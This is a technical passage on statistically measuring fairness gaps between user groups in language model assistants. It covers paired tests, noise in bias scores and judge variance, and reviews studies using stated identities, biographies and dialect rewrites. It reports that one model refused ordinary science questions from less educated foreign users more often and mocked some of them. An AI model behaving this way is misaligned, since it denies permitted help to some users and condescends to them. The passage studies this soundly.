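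The result on demographic parity applies to a language model used as a classifier. If the mix of applicants changes, so does the share of each group that gets a yes. The result on equalized odds concerns protection against any classifier someone might build, including a malicious one, so it does not rule out a particular model with equal error rates on many tasks. A perfectly accurate model would satisfy equalized odds on all of them. A language model also isn't a fixed representation in the relevant sense, because the prompt specifies the task and the model can use gender in one task and ignore it in another.

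High accuracy also limits how large an accuracy gap can be. If a model is at least 99% accurate for every group on some task, no two groups can differ by more than one percentage point, whatever their case mix. This counters the claim of intractability on tasks where models are now close to perfect, though one group's error rate could still be several times another's.

Developers can also reduce violations directly when they have a defined task and labelled data. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) prompted models, including GPT-4o, for the probabilities of each label and each group, then trained a small classifier on those probabilities with a fairness constraint. Across five datasets, this generally gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than leaving the models' predictions uncorrected. On one dataset, it outperformed the alternatives when there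 were fewer than 1,000 training examples. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees even for unknown tasks, but these reduce predictive power when base rates differ. Lechner and colleagues point out that positive results of this kind usually assume access to the population on which fairness will be judged.

Anthis and colleagues could answer that Xian and colleagues' method needs a new classifier, and new data with group labels, for every task, which is hardly feasible for a chatbot that people use for everything. I think that is right. They also concede that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that how far models can partially satisfy the criteria in practice remains an open question. They recommend evaluating models in specific contexts. For a bias score, this means reporting the task and the population along with the number. The same model may have a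 six-point gap among people writing to one benefits office and a larger, smaller or reversed gap at another office with a different mix of applicants.

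## How to estimate a gap and how noise can imitate one

The benefits office measured its six-point accuracy gap on 150 messages from each group. Another 150 from each would almost certainly give a different gap, even if the assistant and its users had not changed. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how much of a gap chance could produce before looking for its cause.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited sample of the same kind would give. For independent groups with n_A and n_B cases, the standard error of the accuracy gap is

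SE(D) = √[Acc(A)(1 − Acc(A))/n_A + Acc(B)(1 − Acc(B))/n_B].

With accuracies of 90% and 84%, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0006 + 0.0009) = 0.039, or 3.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the gap is 6 points, plus or minus about 7.6. That range, from 1.6 points in group B's favour to 13.6 in group A's, includes zero, so the office can't yet say that the assistant serves either group better.

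### The same messages under both identities

Suppose the evaluator instead sends each of 150 messages twice, once with a sign that the sender belongs to group A and once with a sign of group B. The assistant classifies 123 messages correctly both times and 12 wrongly both times. Changing the sign from A to B turns 12 right answers into wrong ones and 3 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy is again 135 out of 150 for A and 126 for B, a gap of six points.

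The standard error is smaller, because the 135 messages with the same result under both identities contribute nothing to the gap:

SE(D) = √[((12 + 3)/150 − 0.06²)/150] = 0.025.

The interval is now 6 points plus or minus 5, or about 1 to 11, which excludes zero. McNemar's test, which uses only the 15 changed answers, gives the same result. If identity made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time.

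*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the rule for two models that answer the same questions, and the algebra is the same for one model under two identities. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the scores, divided by the number of questions. The covariance is positive when the questions that are hard in one condition are also hard in the other. In the example, pairing removes 57% of the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing typically cuts the variance by about half. One model's scores under two identities should usually be more alike than two models' scores, so the reduction may be larger.

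Pairing also gives both identities the same case mix, with equal numbers of eligible people and vague messages, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the gap. But the paired test measures only how the assistant reacts to a sign of identity, not how well it reads the messages that group B's members would write themselves.

### How many cases a gap needs

Ethayarajh considered a hypothetical model that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is five percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. He calculated that an evaluator would need 11,903 examples to call this model biased with 95% confidence. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for this bias, has 3,160 examples, which is enough to establish bias only if the gap is at least 9.75 points.

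These figures come from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its true value. The required number is

n > (2σ² + 2Cδ/(3γ)) × ln(40)/δ²,

where δ is the observed gap, C the largest possible cost of an error, γ the share of examples in the smaller group and σ² the variance of one example's contribution to the gap. Ethayarajh set C to 1 and γ to one half, and assumed that σ² had its maximum value of 4. With two equal groups, an error contributes +2 or −2, depending on the group, and a right answer contributes nothing. The variance is therefore 4 only if the model gets every sentence wrong, in which case there is no gap to find.

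With accuracies near 70%, an ordinary 95% interval around a five-point gap needs about 1,300 examples, half from each group, to exclude zero. That is about a ninth of 11,903. Most of the difference comes from the assumption about variance. The rest arises because the larger figure comes with a guarantee that holds at any sample size, whereas the ordinary interval relies on an approximation that works well only in large samples. By the ordinary calculation, WinoBias is large enough to detect gaps of a little over three points. Ethayarajh's warning about small datasets is still right for smaller gaps, but 11,903 is much too pessimistic for planning.

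With 1,300 examples, an observed gap of five points is just large enough for its confidence interval to exclude zero. But if the true gap is five points, the observed gap will be smaller in about half of all samples, so a study of this size has only a 50% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance, called statistical power, to the usual target of 80% requires about 2,600 examples here.

Miller gives a formula for planning a paired test:

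n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/δ².

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between conditions, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of repeated answers to one question, and K is the number of answers per question in each condition. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. If the benefits assistant's true gap is six points, the office needs about 490 messages from each of two separate groups, or about 210 messages sent under both identities. With 150 separate messages per group, it had only a 34% chance of detecting that gap. In that design, an estimated gap has to reach about 7.6 points before its interval excludes zero, so any study that detected the six-point gap would overstate it.

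### Why the spread across many groups looks too large

Noise makes a signed gap between two groups uncertain but doesn't shift the estimate on average. If evaluators drop the sign, noise pushes the average estimate upward. For example, if the assistant were 87% accurate for both groups, the absolute gap in samples of 150 per group would still average about three points, because an absolute value can't fall below zero.

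Lum and colleagues showed that the same upward bias affects the usual summary metrics for many groups, such as the best-minus-worst gap and the mean absolute deviation. The variance allows an exact derivation. Let Y_k be the observed score of group k, μ_k its true score and σ_k² its sampling variance, with K groups and independent samples. The expected value of Y_k² is μ_k² + σ_k², and the expected value of the squared mean is μ̄² + Σσ_k²/K². The expected sum of squared deviations is therefore

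E[Σ(Y_k − Ȳ)²] = Σ(μ_k − μ̄)² + (1 − 1/K) Σσ_k².

Dividing by K − 1 gives

E[observed variance] = true variance + mean sampling variance.

Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate for each of ten groups, and an evaluator tests it on 100 separate cases per group. The true variance between groups is zero, but the sampling variance of each group's score is 0.8 × 0.2/100 = 0.0016. Noise alone would therefore give the scores a standard deviation of about four points and an average gap of about 12 points between the best and worst groups.

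Dividing the same data into more groups increases this bias. In a simulation by Lum and colleagues with 5,000 people, it grew with the number of equal groups. A model could therefore seem less fair by language than by age only because the evaluator used 40 languages but 15 age bands.

Subtracting an estimate of the mean sampling variance corrects the variance of the group scores. Getting a confidence interval takes more care. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, recalculates the statistic each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. But the observed scores already contain sampling noise, and each redraw adds about the same amount again. In the example with ten groups, the redrawn scores have a variance of about 0.0032, so subtracting 0.0016 leaves a spread of four points even though the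 groups don't differ.

Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both amounts of noise. In their simulations with 100 groups, when all the groups had the same true performance, 95% bootstrap intervals from the uncorrected and singly corrected variances never contained the true value, while the double-corrected intervals contained it at least 99% of the time. When performance did differ, the intervals contained the true value at most 15% of the time without correction, 60 to 68% with one correction and 93 to 95% with two.

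They then trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, 1994 census records of 48,842 people, to predict who earned more than $50,000. The oldest age band made up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in the true positive rate by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The correction removes the evidence for a disparity but does not show that there is none, since a sample of 15 people is unlikely to reveal one.

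### When identities share the same questions

Many tests of language models give every identity the same questions, so the samples are not independent. Vijjini and colleagues did this with 31 identities. Their personalization bias score is a standard deviation across identities, with no correction for noise. Lum and colleagues' result suggests that such a score is too high, but their correction would subtract too much here because it assumes independent samples.

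*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) models each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the question and residual noise. If identities take the place of models, an unusually hard set of questions lowers every identity's score equally, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. The sampling term in Lum and colleagues' equation then becomes the mean sampling variance minus the mean covariance between identities. For example, if ten identities each have a true accuracy of 80%, answer the same 100 questions and have scores with a correlation of 0.9, noise alone produces a spread of about 1.3 points, compared with 4 points if the scores were uncorrelated. The spread is zero if the model ignores identity and always gives the same answer to a given question.

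The remaining noise depends on how randomly the model answers. For example, if a model took a 1,000-question test three times per identity and had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, the spread from noise would be about 0.8 points. Vijjini and colleagues averaged three runs and reported scores, combining safety and utility, between 1.63 and 4.76 for open models. Random answering is therefore unlikely to explain the highest of these scores, but it could account for a good part of the lowest if their tests were about this size.

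A second kind of noise remains after any number of runs. Adding almost any sentence to a prompt can change some answers, for better or worse, so two identities may score differently on the test questions even if neither would be at a disadvantage on new ones. Using more questions reduces this noise, and a control sentence with a socially irrelevant attribute shows how large it is.

The size of a measured gap can also depend on how the test obtains the model's answers. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared personas on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using a small Llama model. The differences between personas were larger when the model wrote out its answers than when the researchers read off the probability of each option. Even with written answers, only one pair of personas differed significantly.

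### How often answers change when nothing changes

Some counterfactual tests report a flip rate, the share of answers that change with the user's or patient's identity. For the benefits assistant, this is 15 out of 150, or 10%. If a model answers at random on borderline cases, some of its answers will also change when the evaluator sends an identical prompt twice.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a clinical agent's decisions change when the patient's description stays the same. They gave the agent sixteen invented medical cases, ten times each, and compared its decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. The decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs on the same case. Across six models, this "instability floor" ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

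They also worked out how the floor relates to the flip rate. Let p be the chance of a yes under one identity and q the chance under the other. Two answers differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The first term is the average floor of the two conditions, and a real effect adds only the square of its size. If changing the identity lowered the benefits assistant's chance of a right answer by six points on every message, it would add 0.36 points to the flip rate. The gap would be real, but nearly all of the 10% would be ordinary instability. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and the direction of the changes, 12 against 3, is more informative than their number.

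Because of the square, a large shift in probability can also produce a small excess in other published flip rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports flip rates for models that grade call-centre staff. Claude Sonnet 4 had a flip rate of 5.41% against a baseline of 1.33%, and DeepSeek-R1 had 10.88% against 9.00%. If the judgements were binary and the baseline was the same in both conditions, these excesses of 4.08 and 1.88 percentage points correspond to typical shifts in probability of about 20 points for Sonnet and 14 for R1.

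Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's choice of words, can reduce instability. Miller advises against it because the evaluator would then be studying a different system from the one people use. It also doesn't always remove the instability. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer stopped giving inconsistent answers, but a model they reached through a commercial service still gave them in 2.3% of comparisons.

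### Noise in quality scores

The benefits assistant's replies averaged 4.1 for group A and 3.9 for group B on the five-point scale. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8, the gap of 0.2 has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8²/150) = 0.092, and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.38. The interval seems to exclude zero, but the formula includes only the variation between messages. A quality score also depends on the wording of the prompt, the name or phrase that signals the group, the reply the model happened to write, and the judge.

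Some of this variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one group's mean from the other's.

| Source of variation | Effect on the gap | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the message | Cancels if both identities send the same messages | Pairing, or more messages |
| Overall severity of the judge | Cancels if the same judge scores both groups | Using the same judges for both |
| Peculiarities of a name or phrase | Remains | More names or phrases per group |
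| Prompt wording that suits one group better | Remains | More wordings |
| Randomness in the replies | Remains | More replies or more messages |
| A judge's preference for one group's style | Remains | More judges, unless they share it |

The choice of names can create an apparent gap between groups. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to rate patients' pain on a scale from 0 to 10. The patients are people in the text, not users, but the same design can be used to compare user groups. When only a name signalled race and sex, the model Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of white men. The study used two white male names, and the average difference was 0.133 points against Greg Baker but 0.010 against Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, a quirk of that name would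 have looked like a difference between groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses five names per group and recalculates its results with each name left out in turn.

Suppose the assistant's average rating varies between names within a group, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the evaluator uses one name per group. The margin of error on the gap of 0.2 then grows from 0.18 to 0.33. Even with 15,000 messages per group it would be 0.28, because adding messages doesn't average out the differences between names. The evaluator also couldn't detect this source of error with only one name per group. With ten names per group and the original 150 messages, the margin falls to 0.20.

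*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes the same point about prompts and judges. For safety ratings and political ideology, standard errors that ignored variation from prompts and judges were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety application, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

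A gap between groups is less sensitive to the choice of judge than an average score is. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance in scores from language models, consistent differences between the judges accounted for 33.4%, and the remaining 32.2% was mostly disagreement about particular texts. The consistent differences would cancel when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, but the disagreement about particular texts would remain, and it becomes a systematic error if it correlates with how a group writes.

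The shares of variance also depend on which quality the score measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling from the same model. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounts for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. Separating these sources takes several replies per prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound because the estimate may include run-to-run noise.

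The format of the question can matter as much as the group. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job, loan and medical cases that differed only in a name. When the models ranked candidates side by side, being listed first gave an advantage as large as any demographic effect measured in the study.

### Clusters and repeated replies

The formulas above assume that each case adds independent information, but three messages from a person who always writes vaguely don't. If the office's 150 messages per group came from 50 people who sent three each, and the results for one person's messages had a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the accuracy gap would grow from 7.6 to 10.7 points. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating each person, rather than each message, as the unit. On a reading test with many questions per passage,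 Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as those that ignored the grouping.

This matters for studies that recruit a few people to write many prompts. Reusens and colleagues' 12,519 prompts came from 124 people, about 100 each. If the results for prompts by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the full set would provide about as much information about the groups as 2,100 independent prompts.

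Repeated replies to one message also form a cluster. They reduce the noise from random wording, but not the noise from the choice of messages. In Miller's example with evenly spread question difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Repetition helps paired comparisons more, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between questions. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks, Wang estimates the smallest significant difference between typical models at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

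### What a difference in ratings means

A mean treats the steps of a rating scale as equal. A gap of 0.2 in the mean rating could arise because one reply in five is a point worse for group B, or because one in twenty drops from 5 to 1. The second pattern probably does more harm, and it is visible only in the full distribution of ratings. A simple way to supplement the mean is to report the share of replies rated below an acceptable level.

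Ceilings can hide a gap. If a judge gives nearly every reply a 5, the scores can't show that one group gets better service. In Young and Matthews' larger test, 9 of 17 model configurations offered the white male reference patient an opioid in at least 95% of responses, so the test could hardly have detected a preference for other patients over him. A scale can also be too coarse to show a gap. Llama 3.2 gave each of six cases one fixed pain rating, whatever the patient's identity, so its gap of zero may reflect the scale more than equal treatment.

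To compare gaps on different scales, researchers often divide each gap by the standard deviation of the ratings. For the benefits assistant, the standardized gap is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A standardized gap depends on the sample as well as the service. A more erratic judge increases the standard deviation, so the same gap looks smaller, while a set of very similar messages reduces it, so the gap looks larger. In paired studies, researchers may instead divide by the standard deviation of the differences, which can give a very different number. Researchers should therefore report the raw gap alongside the standardized one.

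### Testing many groups at once

Vijjini and colleagues' 31 identities form 465 pairs. If no pair differed, testing each at the 5% level would flag about 23 of them on average. Testing only the best- and worst-served groups also makes false positives more likely if those groups are chosen after seeing the results.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, which suits a broad search for gaps that someone will check later. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies these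 corrections to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

An evaluator can also start with a single omnibus test of whether any group differs. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on shared questions. Testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false alarm in 19% of simulations, compared with 4% with a Bonferroni correction and 5% with the omnibus test.

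Corrections make real gaps harder to detect, especially with few cases. Young and Matthews treated the medical case as the unit of analysis. With six cases, their test could not produce a p-value below 0.031, so no comparison could have survived a correction for seven identities. Their main evidence comes from 50 other cases. Across the whole study, 25 of 1,386 comparisons had p-values below 0.05 and none survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Six survived Holm's correction within a single model configuration, and all six favoured Black patients.

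### Showing that a gap is small

A non-significant result does not show that there is no gap. The benefits office's first interval included both zero and a gap of 13 points. To support a claim of "no gap", the evaluator has to choose a margin, the largest gap that would not matter, and show that the true gap lies within it. The usual equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to fall inside the margin.

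Showing that a gap is acceptably small often takes more data than finding one. Suppose the office would accept a difference of two points either way, and accuracy is 87% for both groups. Even if the observed gap were exactly zero, the office would need about 1,530 messages from each group. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses the same two-point margin to compare a detector's accuracy for male and female speakers, with a stricter 99% interval.

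Whether a gap counts as equivalent to zero depends largely on the margin chosen. All 574 of Young and Matthews' differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within one point. They call this margin generous because it is half of a change that matters clinically to patients with chronic pain, so they also tried tighter ones. On the 50 cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point. The evidence was weaker for how often the models offered an opioid. For 9 of those 238 differences, Young and Matthews could not rule out a gap of more than ten percentage points.

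For open-ended output, the result can also depend on the judge. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) tested whether exam questions from different sources were equally good, with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. Scores from an OpenAI judge showed equivalence in accuracy and grounding, but scores from a Gemini judge did not. An evaluator who wants to claim that an assistant's replies are equally good for two groups should therefore choose the margin and the judges before seeing the scores.

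## Experiments scored against an answer key

The benefits office could send each message twice because it already knew whether the sender was eligible. Public benchmarks contain thousands of questions with known answers, so researchers use them for counterfactual tests, changing only the detail that indicates who is asking.

Researchers signal the user's group in three ways:

- A stated identity. The prompt includes a sentence such as "I am a senior citizen", and the question stays the same word for word.
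- A short biography. The user introduces herself in a few sentences that reveal her schooling, her country or her command of English. The question again stays the same.
- A dialect. People or software rewrite the question itself, and nothing else tells the model who is asking. The answer key still applies only if the rewriting keeps the meaning.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them, so the sizes of their gaps are historical. But several researchers have since run similar tests on models from 2025 and 2026.

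### Stated identities

Vijjini and colleagues tested 31 identities covering disability, religion, race, gender, political affiliation, age and sexuality. They put the user's identity in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They had to word it carefully because models sometimes answered as if the user's identity were their own. For example, when the user was described as a senior citizen, one answer to a mathematics question began "Let's see, my dear."

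To choose a wording, they tested 14 on GPT-3.5 by asking the model to identify the user and itself. The imprinting rate is how often the model identified the user correctly, and the leakage rate is how often it claimed the user's identity as its own. "I am {identity}" had an imprinting rate of 80.8% but a leakage rate of 76.9%. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" before it raised imprinting to 92.3% and cut leakage to zero, so they used that version.

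For their two axes, they measured utility as accuracy, for instance on 285 MMLU questions, and safety as the percentage of unsafe requests that the model does not fulfil. If f(u) is the pair of scores for identity u, and μ is the average pair over all identities, the personalization bias score is

PB = √(mean of ‖f(u) − μ‖²).

PB is a standard deviation in two dimensions, so PB² is the variance of utility plus the variance of safety. The open models with scores of 1.63 to 4.76 included Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral.

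Measuring utility and safety together shows trade-offs that accuracy alone would miss. Telling a model that the user was a minor typically made it safer, which may be what a developer wants. But a combined score can't serve as a discriminative bias score, because only the utility part concerns right and wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation was 1.45 points in utility and 1.34 in safety, which gives a PB of about 2. If utility scores followed a bell curve, a standard deviation of 1.45 across 31 identities would mean a gap of about six points between the best- and worst-served identities.

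The wording of the system prompt greatly affected safety. When the prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to tailor its responses to the user's background and experiences, the spread in safety rose from 1.34 to 5.41, with safety scores of 62% for Hispanic users and 85% for Caucasian users. The spread in utility fell slightly, to 1.19. An evaluator who looked only at the combined score would conclude that the model had become much more biased and miss that its accuracy had become slightly more even across groups.

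Noise inflates this score, as it does any standard deviation across groups. With 285 questions, three runs and accuracy near 70%, random variation in the answers alone could produce a spread in utility of up to about 1.6 points. Vijjini and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 three times without an identity and got an accuracy of 69.6% plus or minus 2.4 points. Accuracy for 12 of the 31 identities fell outside that range, but the researchers ran each identity only once, and a single run varies more than an average of three.

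The paper also gives two different values for what appears to be the same test. With the same model (Llama 3.1 8B), system prompt and datasets, PB is 1.98 in one analysis and 3.53 in another. In the second analysis, an instruction not to let reasoning or safety depend on identity reduced PB from 3.53 to 1.84. That reduction of 1.69 is only slightly larger than the difference of 1.55 between the two baselines.

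In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same system prompt with 18 identities on newer models. They replaced the standard deviation with the mean absolute deviation, which is never larger, so their values are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They also scored accuracy separately from safety.

| Average deviation in accuracy (points) | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
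|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.50 | 4.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Most of these deviations are under one point. When Zhang and colleagues removed irrelevant identities from the prompt before the model answered, deviations of 0.15 to 0.35 points remained on these two tests. The model then received almost the same text for every identity, so the remaining deviations are a rough estimate of the noise. They suggest that about half of Llama 3.3's deviation on MMLU-Pro was noise, but almost none of gpt-oss's.

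They also tested whether identity changes the information in a model or only its answers. They trained simple classifiers to tell true from false answers using Llama 3.3's internal activations. The classifiers were 86 to 87% accurate whatever the identity, whereas the model's own accuracy on TruthfulQA differed by up to 3.8 points across identities. This is evidence that the information was still there when the model answered wrongly, at least in the parts of the network they examined.

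### Biographies

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found larger gaps using biographies of users. The researchers varied education, English proficiency and country of origin, and put each biography before 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, and compared the results with a control without a biography.

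On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. On SciQ, Claude's drop for less educated users was clearly significant. Llama 3's drop was significant only for the less educated non-native speaker, and only at the lenient 10% level. GPT-4 showed no significant drop. For highly educated users from the United States, China and Iran, only Claude had significant drops, and only for Iranians.

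These biographies differ in more than one trait. The less educated American is Jimmy from a small Texas town, who says he "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing, hunting and whittling. The highly educated one is Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston who plays the violin. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatured, which may exaggerate the results. In a further experiment, they kept hobbies and wording as similar as possible and changed education and country. The table gives accuracy on SciQ in percent.

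| | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude scored 2.4 points lower for a less educated American than for a highly educated one, but 25.5 points lower when both users were Iranian. Testing education and nationality separately would have missed most of this gap. Llama 3 scored at least 11 points lower with any biography than in the control, which had none, and it did better for the less educated American than for the highly educated one. Its drop from the control therefore mostly measures the effect of adding a biography, so evaluators have to compare biographies with each other to measure a performance gap between user groups.

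The exact text of a biography matters, as does the choice of name. In another of their experiments, Claude's accuracy on SciQ was about 80% for two other less educated Iranians, a man and a woman, compared with 69.3% in this one.

Jimmy's biography both describes his education and imitates his way of speaking, so it can't show which of the two matters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) follows up by comparing stated identities with dialect, including in open-ended tasks. Some evidence suggests that style alone can affect performance. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in the writing styles of invented people. Fourteen of these personas ranked in the bottom quarter on all three benchmarks for at least six of ten models, and nine of the 14 had less than a high-school education.

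Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the education gap. Developers train models on human ratings, and raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could then learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Their experiment did not test this explanation.

### Counting refusals

Some of the drop in Claude's accuracy comes from refusals. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% of questions asked without a biography and 3.01% from less educated Americans. It declined to tell a Russian villager which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. When the same question came without a biography, it correctly answered nuclear bombs. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions from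 every type of user.

Suppose a model refuses a share r of questions and answers the rest with accuracy a. Its accuracy over all questions is then (1 − r) × a. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted accuracy this way, so a gap can come from differences in refusals or in accuracy on answered questions. The table shows how Claude's gap would change under other ways of counting. The accuracy for less educated foreign users is an average over the five biographies with published figures, and both columns average the two datasets. The split between refusals and accuracy is approximate because the refusal rate also covers a sixth biography, the Russian villager's.

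| Treatment of refusals | No biography | Less educated foreign users | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as errors: correct answers | 86.9% | 75.7% | 11.2 |
| Dropped: correct answers among those given | 90.1% | 84.9% | 5.2 |
| Reported apart: wrong answers | 9.5% | 13.4% | 3.9 |
| Reported apart: refusals | 3.6% | 10.9% | 7.3 |

Excluding refusals halves the gap, and refusals account for about two thirds of the original 11.2 points. The choice of remedy therefore depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. A developer who saw only the first row might try to improve the model's knowledge of science, even though most of the gap came from refusals.

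Dropping refusals also weakens the counterfactual design. The model refuses different questions for different users, so the users are no longer compared on the same questions, and case mix can again affect the gap. If the model tends to refuse questions it would have got wrong, dropping them makes its service look best for the users it refuses most. Evaluators can restore the pairing by keeping only the questions that the model answered for both users, but this leaves out the questions it refused for only one of them. Reporting wrong answers and refusals separately avoids both problems.

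A correct answer can still serve the user badly, and scoring against an answer key doesn't capture this. Claude correctly told the villager that the answer to one question was a bar graph, but did so in mock broken English, ending a sentence with "da?" Poole-Dayan and colleagues also checked the tone of refusals by hand. They found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

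### Questions rewritten by speakers of a dialect

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built ReDial, a benchmark that pairs 1,216 prompts in standardized English with versions in African American English (AAE). The prompts come from seven existing benchmarks of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote them, including people with a background in computer science for the programming tasks. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural. People who did not speak AAE then checked that the rewrites kept the essential information, with GPT-4o as a second check.

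Average accuracy across all models was 59.7% in standardized English and 52.9% in AAE, a gap of 6.8 points. The drop was significant for every model except Llama 3 8B (McNemar's test, corrected for multiple comparisons). GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 11.6 points. The gap was 5.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.6 for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

GPT-4o's overall gap comes mostly from the planning problems, which ask how long a set of steps takes when some can run in parallel. Its accuracy on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. These problems make up a fifth of ReDial, so they contribute about 9.3 of the 11.6 points. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its overall gap to 4.3 points. Lin and colleagues also asked models to rephrase the prompt in standardized English before answering. This generally raised accuracy in both versions, but accuracy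 on AAE prompts remained below the models' accuracy on standardized English without rephrasing. The replies also tended to be longer, so they cost more.

### Why synthetic dialect gives smaller gaps

Lin and colleagues tried to find out what causes these drops by reproducing them artificially. They first suspected that AAE is simply less familiar to the models. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and for Llama 3.1 70B it averaged 9.4 on the standardized prompts and 17.5 on the AAE prompts. They added typos to the standardized prompts until the perplexity exceeded that of the AAE prompts. Accuracy fell, but the larger models still did worse on AAE than on the misspelled text.

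Next, they used software rules to insert grammatical features of AAE. Accuracy generally fell as they added more features, but even the densest version caused a smaller drop than the human rewriting. One likely reason is that grammar rules leave out conventional phrases. For example, an AAE speaker rewrote "encode the answer" as "wrap it up". The words that best distinguished the human rewrites from the originals included "up", "gon" and "gotta", and their frequency predicted GPT-4o's drops somewhat better than the grammatical features did (correlations of −0.32 and −0.26).

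Some of the human rewriting may also have made the task less precise. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement rather than an instruction about what to name the function. This could be a failure to understand AAE, but the sentence is also less explicit than a typical programming prompt. An equally informal version written by speakers of standardized English would be a useful control.

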